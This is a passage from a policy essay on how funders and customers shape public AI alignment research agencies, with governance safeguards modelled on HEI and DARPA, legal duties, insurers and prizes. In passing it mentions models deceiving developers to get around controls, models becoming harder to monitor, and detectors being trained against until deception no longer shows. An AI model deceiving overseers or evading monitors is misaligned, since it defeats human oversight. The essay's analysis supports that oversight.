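| OpenAI | £5.6 million, announced in February 2026 | Zico Kolter, one of the programme's advisers, joined its board in 2024 |
| Anthropic | A funder since the launch in July 2025 | AISI recommends its list of research problems to applicants |
| Google DeepMind | Not among the named funders | Sydney Levine, one of the advisers, is a researcher there; AISI recommends its list of problems too |

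OpenAI says that its grant did not influence the selection process, and only increased the number of expert-reviewed projects that could be funded. The dates support this, because teams had to submit full applications by 15 October 2025, four months before the grant became public. OpenAI could therefore hardly have shaped the first round's topics by paying for them. The rules allow funders to use their own criteria, so it might still have had a say in which approved projects its money went to, although its statement, taken at face value, rules that out.

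Anthropic had more opportunity to influence the agenda. *The Alignment Project*, the UK government's official launch notice, lists Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business as supporters before anyone had applied. This does not show that Anthropic used the opportunity, and the agenda does not look like one that a company wrote for its own benefit, since a developer mainly looking for useful tools would probably not have started with complexity theory.

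Google does not appear among the programme's funders, but DeepMind can still influence the research. One of its researchers is among the advisers who, AISI says, will "guide the direction and research focus" of the programme, and AISI refers applicants to DeepMind's list of problems for ideas. The most obvious explanation is that AI companies employ many of the people who know most about alignment. Even a programme that took no corporate money would have to decide how much to listen to them. Other advisers come from outside the companies, including university researchers in computer science and psychology and the head of Redwood Research, a non-profit.

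The ownership rules give the companies little special access to the results. DSIT's licence goes to the government, and when a team publishes its work, a developer that contributed nothing can read it on the same day as OpenAI. A funder could negotiate more access in its own agreement. Even without one, a company that takes part may hear about promising work earlier and get to know researchers it might later want to hire. These would be ordinary benefits of funding research, and they might help with adoption, because people are more likely to use a method if they know its inventors.

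A more serious suspicion is that the institute will avoid research that would embarrass the companies, because it needs their cooperation to test their models. The institute does have this incentive, but no public case shows it acting that way. Its testers found weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, which is some evidence against the suspicion, although the companies could fix those weaknesses before they told the public. A harder test would be a grantee finding a problem that a funder could not fix quickly and did not want to discuss.

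Publicity is the easiest benefit to document. The government put OpenAI and Microsoft in the headline of its February announcement, above the scientists who would do the research, and a company can cite a grant like this whenever someone asks whether it takes safety seriously. Still, the grant paid for research that would otherwise have needed other funding, and the publicity cost the public very little.

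A second round would have been a better test of influence than the first, because OpenAI and Microsoft would have been funders while AISI was deciding what to ask for. If AISI's priorities had then moved towards tools that companies could use within 18 months, that would have been some evidence that funding gives companies influence over research topics.

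## Design choices that limit a customer's influence

An agency can have good reasons for choosing the project its customer wants, so nobody can tell from its choices alone whether the customer has distorted them. In a hypothetical example, Project A would detect deception in future AI models. It would be worth 100 units to the public if used, but has only a 10% chance of adoption. Project B is an override for military AI agents. It would be worth 30 units if used, and has a 70% chance of adoption because the armed forces already want it.

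An agency that cared only about the public would multiply each project's value by its chance of adoption. Project A scores 10 and Project B scores 21, so the agency should fund B, even though nobody has pressured it. It should choose A only if A's chance of adoption rose above 21%.

Suppose the agency instead asks the armed forces what each project is worth. They would only occasionally use a deception detector, so they value A at 20 and B at 80.

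| Whose valuation | Project | Value if used | Chance of adoption | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public's | A: detecting deception | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| The public's | B: military override | 30 | 70% | 21 |
| The customer's | A: detecting deception | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| The customer's | B: military override | 80 | 70% | 56 |

The agency funds B under either valuation. With the public's valuation, it would switch to A if A's chance of adoption slightly more than doubled. With the customer's valuation, it would still fund B even if A were certain to be adopted, because A would score only 20 against B's 56.

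The 70% is useful information about adoption, but the 80 is a distortion. An agency should therefore ask customers whether they would use a result, and ask someone else how much the public would gain. In practice, the information is hard to separate from the distortion, because a customer that wants B has a strong incentive to exaggerate its chance of adopting it.

The calculation also leaves out whether the armed forces would pay for B themselves. If there is more than about a 52% chance that they would, the agency's money adds fewer than 10 units on average, and A becomes the better choice.

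### Who chooses the projects

The simplest protection is to reserve part of the budget, perhaps 30%, for projects that do not have to show anyone will adopt their results. Project A could then compete on its value of 100. The nearest precedent is DARPA's 60% target for high-risk projects in the late 1990s, although that target was about risk rather than customers.

A reserved share mainly protects the choice of projects from customers' influence. It also gives researchers more freedom in how they specify a problem, because they have no customer to satisfy. However, some of the money will fund work that nobody ever uses. Managers under pressure may also fill the reserved share with projects a customer already likes, so the agency should set the rule early. Eoin O'Sullivan, a Cambridge innovation researcher, warned before ARIA opened that chasing quick wins changes an agency's culture, which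 "sets in very early" (CIIP's *ARIA and the value of challenge-led innovation* (2021)).

Another protection is to have several customers and give none of them a majority on the body that selects projects. The customers also need to want different things, which having many of them does not guarantee. For example, eleven of AI Forge's thirteen government sponsors work in defence or intelligence.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American non-profit that funds research on air pollution, is a better model. In 1977 the Clean Air Act required car companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a bad relationship, and each produced science to defend its own position. In 1980 the two sides set up HEI and agreed to fund it jointly.

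*Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, by HEI's president (Greenbaum 2022), explains how HEI limits the influence of both the EPA and industry. The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on HEI's board members. The board then appoints a research committee without consulting the sponsors, and that committee chooses all the studies by competition. The EPA and industry would each notice if the other started to influence the research.

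An alignment agency could set up a committee with seats for developers, security agencies, regulators and groups that represent the people AI systems affect. Developers and security agencies together should not hold a majority, because both want operators to control AI systems. The main drawback is that committees decide slowly. They also tend to compromise on cautious projects, which ARPA-style agencies try to avoid. To limit this, the committee could choose the research problems and the managers, and let the managers pick the teams.

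*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes a way to reduce a large customer's influence without a committee. Developers would contribute to the safety projects they liked, and the government would top up each project using a formula called quadratic finance, which favours projects with broad support. In its standard form, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one company gives £1 million, the total is £1 million and the government adds nothing. If four companies give £250,000 each, the square roots are 500 each and sum to 2,000, so the total is £4 million and the government adds £3 million.

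This would work well for research that every developer needs but none wants to pay for alone. It would not help a project that no developer supports, even if the public needs it badly. A company could also cheat by splitting its contribution among subsidiaries.

An agency can also accept a customer's money without giving the customer a veto. The EPA gave HEI $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). Sponsors can suggest priorities for HEI's five-year plans but have no part in selecting, overseeing or reviewing the studies. Britain's Alignment Project gives funders more influence, since each may score applications by its own criteria.

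HEI's sponsors still have some power, because they decide every five years whether to renew their funding. Having two main sponsors limits each one's power, since HEI could probably survive the loss of one for a while. The drawback of this arrangement is that some customers will contribute less, or nothing, if they can't control how the agency spends their money.

### Keeping the transition staff separate

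An agency needs staff who understand its users, but those staff don't have to choose its projects. The agency could put them in a separate transition office that looks for adopters once the research begins to work. From the start, the office could tell researchers facts about users' systems, such as how quickly a monitoring tool has to respond, without having a vote on what to fund.

DARPA has part of this arrangement. In *Technology to Impact*, Bishop (2024), speaking for DARPA's Adaptive Capabilities Office at a defence industry event, listed, among other problems, that research programmes have to plan for transition before the technology exists. DARPA's commercial staff also help research teams find investors and buyers. Teams that worked with them raised about $987 million in private capital between 2022 and June 2024, although some would surely have raised money anyway.

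Bishop's main example also shows how a transition office can restore the customer's influence. Constellation, an agreement that DARPA signed with US Cyber Command in May 2024, is a "user-directed" pipeline for developing new cyber capabilities. Companies that do cyber research work in it alongside the firms that assemble Cyber Command's systems. This is a sensible way to supply one military command, but it gives that command a lot of influence over the specification. If an alignment agency made a similar agreement with a developer, it would be doing that developer's product research.

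Strict separation also has a drawback, because the transition staff may discover only at the end that a method needs access no company will grant, or that it makes a model ten times slower. ARPA-E's market advisers avoid such surprises by starting work before the award is final, but this gives them more opportunity to steer the research.

### Who judges the results

Independent testing prevents a customer from declaring a project a success, even if the customer has influenced everything else about it. At HEI, a second committee, separate from the one that chose the studies, reviews every result. HEI has also checked other people's work. In the 1990s, two large American studies had linked air pollution to early death, and the EPA, industry and Congress all wanted them checked. HEI arranged a complete reanalysis with access to all the data, and it largely confirmed the findings.

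For Project A, one outside team would try to reproduce the detector's results on a model the inventors had not used, and another would try to train a model that deceives people without triggering the detector. ARIA plans something similar with its Red Teams. The agency would judge the project by how well the detector did in these tests, not by whether a customer liked it.

Testers, however, answer only the question they are given. The hackers who attacked DARPA's verified drone could show that it resisted a takeover, but not that it was safe for people on the ground. Someone other than the customer therefore has to write the test.

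Independent review is also slow. When GAO audited the institute in 1986, six years after its founding, the institute had completed four projects and had 49 under way (GAO's *Air Quality Standards*). An alignment agency that worked at this pace would publish findings about models that were no longer in use.

Guaranteed publication stops a customer from hiding a result. HEI publishes all its findings, positive and negative, with a commentary from the review committee. Under a similar rule, a developer that helped pay for a monitoring tool could not hide a finding that the tool fails on the developer's own models. Open licences let other people use whatever works, as the Chinese carmaker NIO did with seL4. Neither rule affects which projects an agency chooses. The drawbacks are that companies may refuse to share their best models with researchers who will publish everything, and that some results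 could help people do harm.

The table compares how well the six measures protect each part of the research. The ratings are rough judgements based on these precedents, since nobody has tested the measures on an alignment programme.

| Measure | Selection | Specification | Evaluation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved share with no adoption test | Strong | Some | Little | More unused results |
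| Several customers, none with a majority | Strong if they want different things | Some | Some | Slow decisions and compromises |
| Co-funding without a veto | Strong | Some | Some | Smaller contributions |
| Separate transition office | Some | Some | Little | Problems discovered late |
| Independent testing | Little | Little | Strong | Time and money |
| Publication and open licences | Little | Little | Some | Misuse, and less access to models |

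None of the measures strongly protects the specification, because managers, researchers and users work out so much of it in conversation. An agency could at least publish the constraints on each project and say who asked for them. If DARPA had done this for AI Forge, outsiders would know who wanted researchers to correct AI agents "without degrading mission performance". The agency could also let researchers suggest the problem, and there is good evidence on what happens when agencies do this.

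### Does insulation produce shelfware?

Critics can object that this insulation separates researchers from the only people who might use their work. O'Sullivan argues that an agency needs a client, a community or a set of organisations that can "pull the technology through". DARPA has such a client in the Defense Department, but ARPA-E does not. On this view, a well-insulated agency would choose Project A, do it well, and still produce a detector that no company could run.

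The best evidence for limiting a customer's influence comes from the US Air Force, which gives research grants to small companies. It ran two kinds of grant competition at the same time. In conventional competitions it described the product it wanted, and in open ones it let companies propose their own ideas. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found in *Opening Up Military Innovation* that the open grants increased both commercial innovation and the military's adoption of new technology. The conventional grants had no positive effect on new technology, and did more to lock companies into the grant programme.

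The study is convincing because it compared similar companies. Its earlier version, *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), describes a regression discontinuity design, in which the researchers compared companies that scored just high enough to win a grant with companies in the same competition that just missed out. These companies should be very similar, so later differences between them are probably due to the grant. The researchers also found evidence that the open competitions succeeded partly because of openness itself, and not only because they attracted different companies.

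The Air Force was still a potential buyer, though, and the companies presumably wanted to sell to it. The study therefore shows that a customer can give up control of the specification and still get useful research, but not that an agency can do without a customer.

HEI comes closer to showing that insulated research can still be used. Health Effects Institute (2025) says its studies have informed American air quality standards and companies' decisions about technology. This is the institute's own account, but the EPA is unlikely to have kept funding the research for decades if it had been useless. Greenbaum said HEI would have failed if its work did not support smarter decisions.

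HEI's sponsors needed evidence they could trust, because the law required car companies to test their emissions and the EPA to set air quality standards. HEI could keep them out of the research, knowing they would still need the results. Most alignment researchers lack this advantage, so the critics are right about agencies that insulate their research and do nothing else. An agency, or more often the government behind it, also has to give someone a reason to adopt the results.

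### Legal duties on developers

Suppose a new law raises Project A's chance of adoption from 10% to 25%. A's score rises to 25, above B's 21, so the agency switches to A without changing its scoring method. Current laws in Europe and the United States could have some of this effect, but probably not much.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent companies the first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models that pose "systemic risk" (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

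In November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A reliable way to detect deception would help both companies answer. But the most demanding European duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which three organisations, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations.

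The United States has no comparable federal law. A framework the White House published in June 2026 lets the government test models before release, but only if companies volunteer. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest proposals failed and that the more modest ones that passed mirror what the industry already does. Legislators in both New York and California considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the idea. The laws that passed will therefore not make companies adopt much that is new.

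Illinois went further by requiring large developers, from January 2028, to pay an independent auditor to check every year whether they are complying with the law, and to publish a redacted version of the report. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law covers the risk that a model will escape its developer's control, but the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed the rules and its own safety framework. A developer that had promised only a weak test for deception might therefore still pass.

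The FRONTIER Act, a bill that six members of Congress from both parties introduced in July 2026, would create much stronger demand. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards were good enough, not just whether they had followed their own plans. Developers would also have to report serious cases in which a model deceived them to get around their controls. They would need a way to detect such deception to report it reliably, so the bill would in effect create a market for Project A.

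The bill's future is too uncertain to plan a research programme around it yet. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it has been in House committees since 23 July, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. If enacted, it would stop states from imposing their own audit and transparency duties for catastrophic risks, so federal audits would replace the Illinois ones.

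In the meantime, state laws may have effects beyond the states that pass them. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard, since running a separate safety programme for each state would be awkward.

### How a rule turns a regulator into a customer

A regulator can become a research agency's customer without buying or using an alignment method. Suppose a law requires developers to show that their models do not deceive the people supervising them. A developer submits a test that its model has passed, and the regulator has to decide whether the test is any good. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team of that size could not invent a new method for every risk, so it would have good reason to ask a public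 research agency for one and perhaps help pay for it.

Once the regulator accepts a method, developers have a reason to use it, because it is the safest way to comply with the law. The regulator thus helps bring the agency's results into use, as the military services do for DARPA, but it has more power over the final users than the services have. The regulator also comes closer than a developer or an army to representing the people an AI system affects.

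A regulator will prefer tests that give a clear pass or fail, stand up in court and need few staff. These are good qualities, but they favour research on problems that are easy to measure. A theory of why models become deceptive may be of no immediate use to an inspector but more valuable in the long run.

The law also determines which harms a regulator must address. In Illinois and California, a catastrophic risk means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that makes millions of people slightly more dependent on it would not meet that definition. The European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights, so a regulator in Brussels would probably ask for broader research than one in Illinois. From December 2027, some organisations will also have to assess how a high-risk AI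 system would affect people's rights before using it in the EU.

Auditors could also become customers, and they need closer oversight than regulators. Under both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays the organisation that checks it. An auditor that hopes to keep the contract has reason to prefer an easy test to a revealing one, and would bring that preference to any research agency it worked with. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem aware of this, since the bill would require GAO to report every year on whether the verification organisations were independent of the AI industry.

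A rule could also keep an outdated method in use. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that governments should start with transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A law that named today's best deception detector could require developers to keep running it after models had learned to evade it. Legislators could avoid this by setting the goal in law and letting the regulator revise the list of acceptable methods every year, with a public research agency supplying new ones.

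### Buyers, standards and insurers

Governments can also create demand when they buy AI systems. A health department could refuse to buy a chatbot unless outside researchers had tested it for misleading answers. This needs less political agreement than a law for the whole industry, and the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to do it. If the supplier improved the chatbot to meet this requirement, it might make the same improvement for its other customers, because maintaining a separate model for one buyer is expensive.

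A government buyer is still a customer and will write purchasing conditions that suit itself. A defence ministry's conditions would probably concern security and obedience. It may also press a supplier to remove limits on a model's use, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Purchasing conditions are therefore more useful for alignment when they come from schools, hospitals and courts, whose users are often the people at risk.

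Technical standards can spread a method to companies that have never dealt with the agency that funded it. DARPA counts the creation of a new standard as a form of transition, alongside military use and commercial sales. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI already spreads methods in a similar way. Developers can sign the code or show in another way that they comply with the law, so following its recommendations becomes the easiest way to comply.

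Writing standards takes years of meetings, and large companies can afford to send more people than other groups can. A developer that had no influence over a research programme could still weaken the standards based on its results, for example by getting a committee to accept a cheaper test. A research agency could pay independent scientists and consumer groups to attend, which would cost very little compared with the research.

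Insurers might also demand safety measures, since they would have to pay for accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for an AI insurance company, describes how insurers can charge risky companies more, inspect them or refuse to cover them. Some insurers have funded safety research. But insurance also gives a company less reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay if something goes wrong. Insurers in other industries have sometimes set prices too low to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

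The article concludes that insurance could make AI developers safer, but probably only if governments intervene. It favours a narrow requirement for the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, rather than a broad one that also covers routine accidents. Ideally, the developers would jointly own one specialist insurer, and none could meet the requirement just by insuring itself through a subsidiary.

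Such an insurer could be a good customer for Project A. Each developer would share the cost of the others' disasters, so each would want the others to use the detector. But the developers would own the insurer, and it would care mainly about harms that lead to claims. It would have little interest in a system that misled people in ways they never discovered or could not take to court.

### Prizes and advance commitments

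A prize rewards whoever solves a stated problem, so the funder does not have to choose a team or ask who will adopt the result. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) proposes prizes of at least $1 million for AI that benefits the public, and cites DARPA's 2004 race for self-driving vehicles as a precedent. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests rewards of millions or even billions of dollars for breakthroughs in AI safety, so that progress on safety could be as profitable as progress on capabilities.

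Prizes make it harder for a customer to influence who gets the money, but they give a lot of power to whoever writes the winning condition. They also don't guarantee adoption. In 2009 Netflix awarded $1 million to a team that had improved Netflix's predictions of how users would rate films. Netflix was both the funder and the customer, and had chosen the target itself, but it never put the full winning system into use because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

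*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* also suggests research centres that would run for three to five years and could define and revise the test for a related prize. The centres may be the more useful idea for alignment, because researchers still do not agree on what a winning entry would have to show.

An advance purchase commitment, like the American government's orders for COVID-19 vaccines, deals with adoption more directly. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) adapts this idea to research by AI scientists, with bounties that software could pay automatically. An alignment agency could promise to pay for the first 10,000 hours of independent monitoring that met a published standard. A start-up could then raise money to build the monitoring tool without first persuading a developer to buy it. A purchase commitment would be harder to use for a training method,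 because only the developer can use the method, so the government would have to pay a company to change its own product.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* also discusses a voucher scheme based on one for medicines. In the United States, a company that develops a drug for a neglected disease can earn a faster official review of another drug, or sell that right to someone else. A developer that adopted an expensive safety method could earn a faster review of its next model. The voucher would be worth something only if developers had to wait for a compulsory review before releasing a model, and American federal law requires no such review. It would also be an odd reward for safety, because regulators would have less time to examine another model.

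### Which measures work together

A reserved share of funding works best alongside a legal duty. The share can fund Project A before anyone wants it, and the duty can later give developers a reason to use it. Together they could end the deadlock that seL4's supporters complain about, because a public agency would pay to develop the technology before any law required it.

Independent testing and guaranteed publication also support each other. A test does little good if a customer can hide the result, and a published claim is more credible if someone who was not hoping to confirm it has checked it. Both are much easier when several customers pay into one fund, because no single company can then threaten the agency's funding over a bad result.

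The most serious conflict is between releasing results openly and limiting how much they help capability research. A better way to catch a model's mistakes can also help a developer train a more capable model. Open release can also make a safety method less reliable. If everyone has Project A's detector, a developer could train a model until the detector stopped reporting deception, and might end up with a model that still deceived people but no longer showed the signs the detector picks up. The developer might do this in good faith, believing it was fixing the problem.

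ARIA originally planned to publish its software tools and keep its machine-learning work secret for a similar reason. An alignment agency could publish every project's findings and failures but withhold some code and test cases. Independent reviewers could decide what to withhold, and each item could become public after two years unless they chose to keep withholding it. This would give up some of the protection that openness provides, because customers would try to influence the reviewers and a security agency can describe almost any useful result as dangerous.

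Measuring success by independent testing can also undermine efforts to reserve part of the budget for long-term work. A red team can attack a detector, but it can't do much to test a new theory of how deception develops. If the agency judged every project this way, researchers would avoid theory even when using the money set aside for it. Theoretical projects need expert reviewers who can judge whether an idea is right and worth pursuing.

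Creating demand for the agency's results can also weaken its insulation from customers, because whoever supplies the demand becomes a customer. A regulator that needs a test by next spring may press the agency as hard as a general would, and it will be harder to refuse because it speaks for the public. The agency should treat the regulator like its other customers, with a seat on the body that selects research but no majority or veto.
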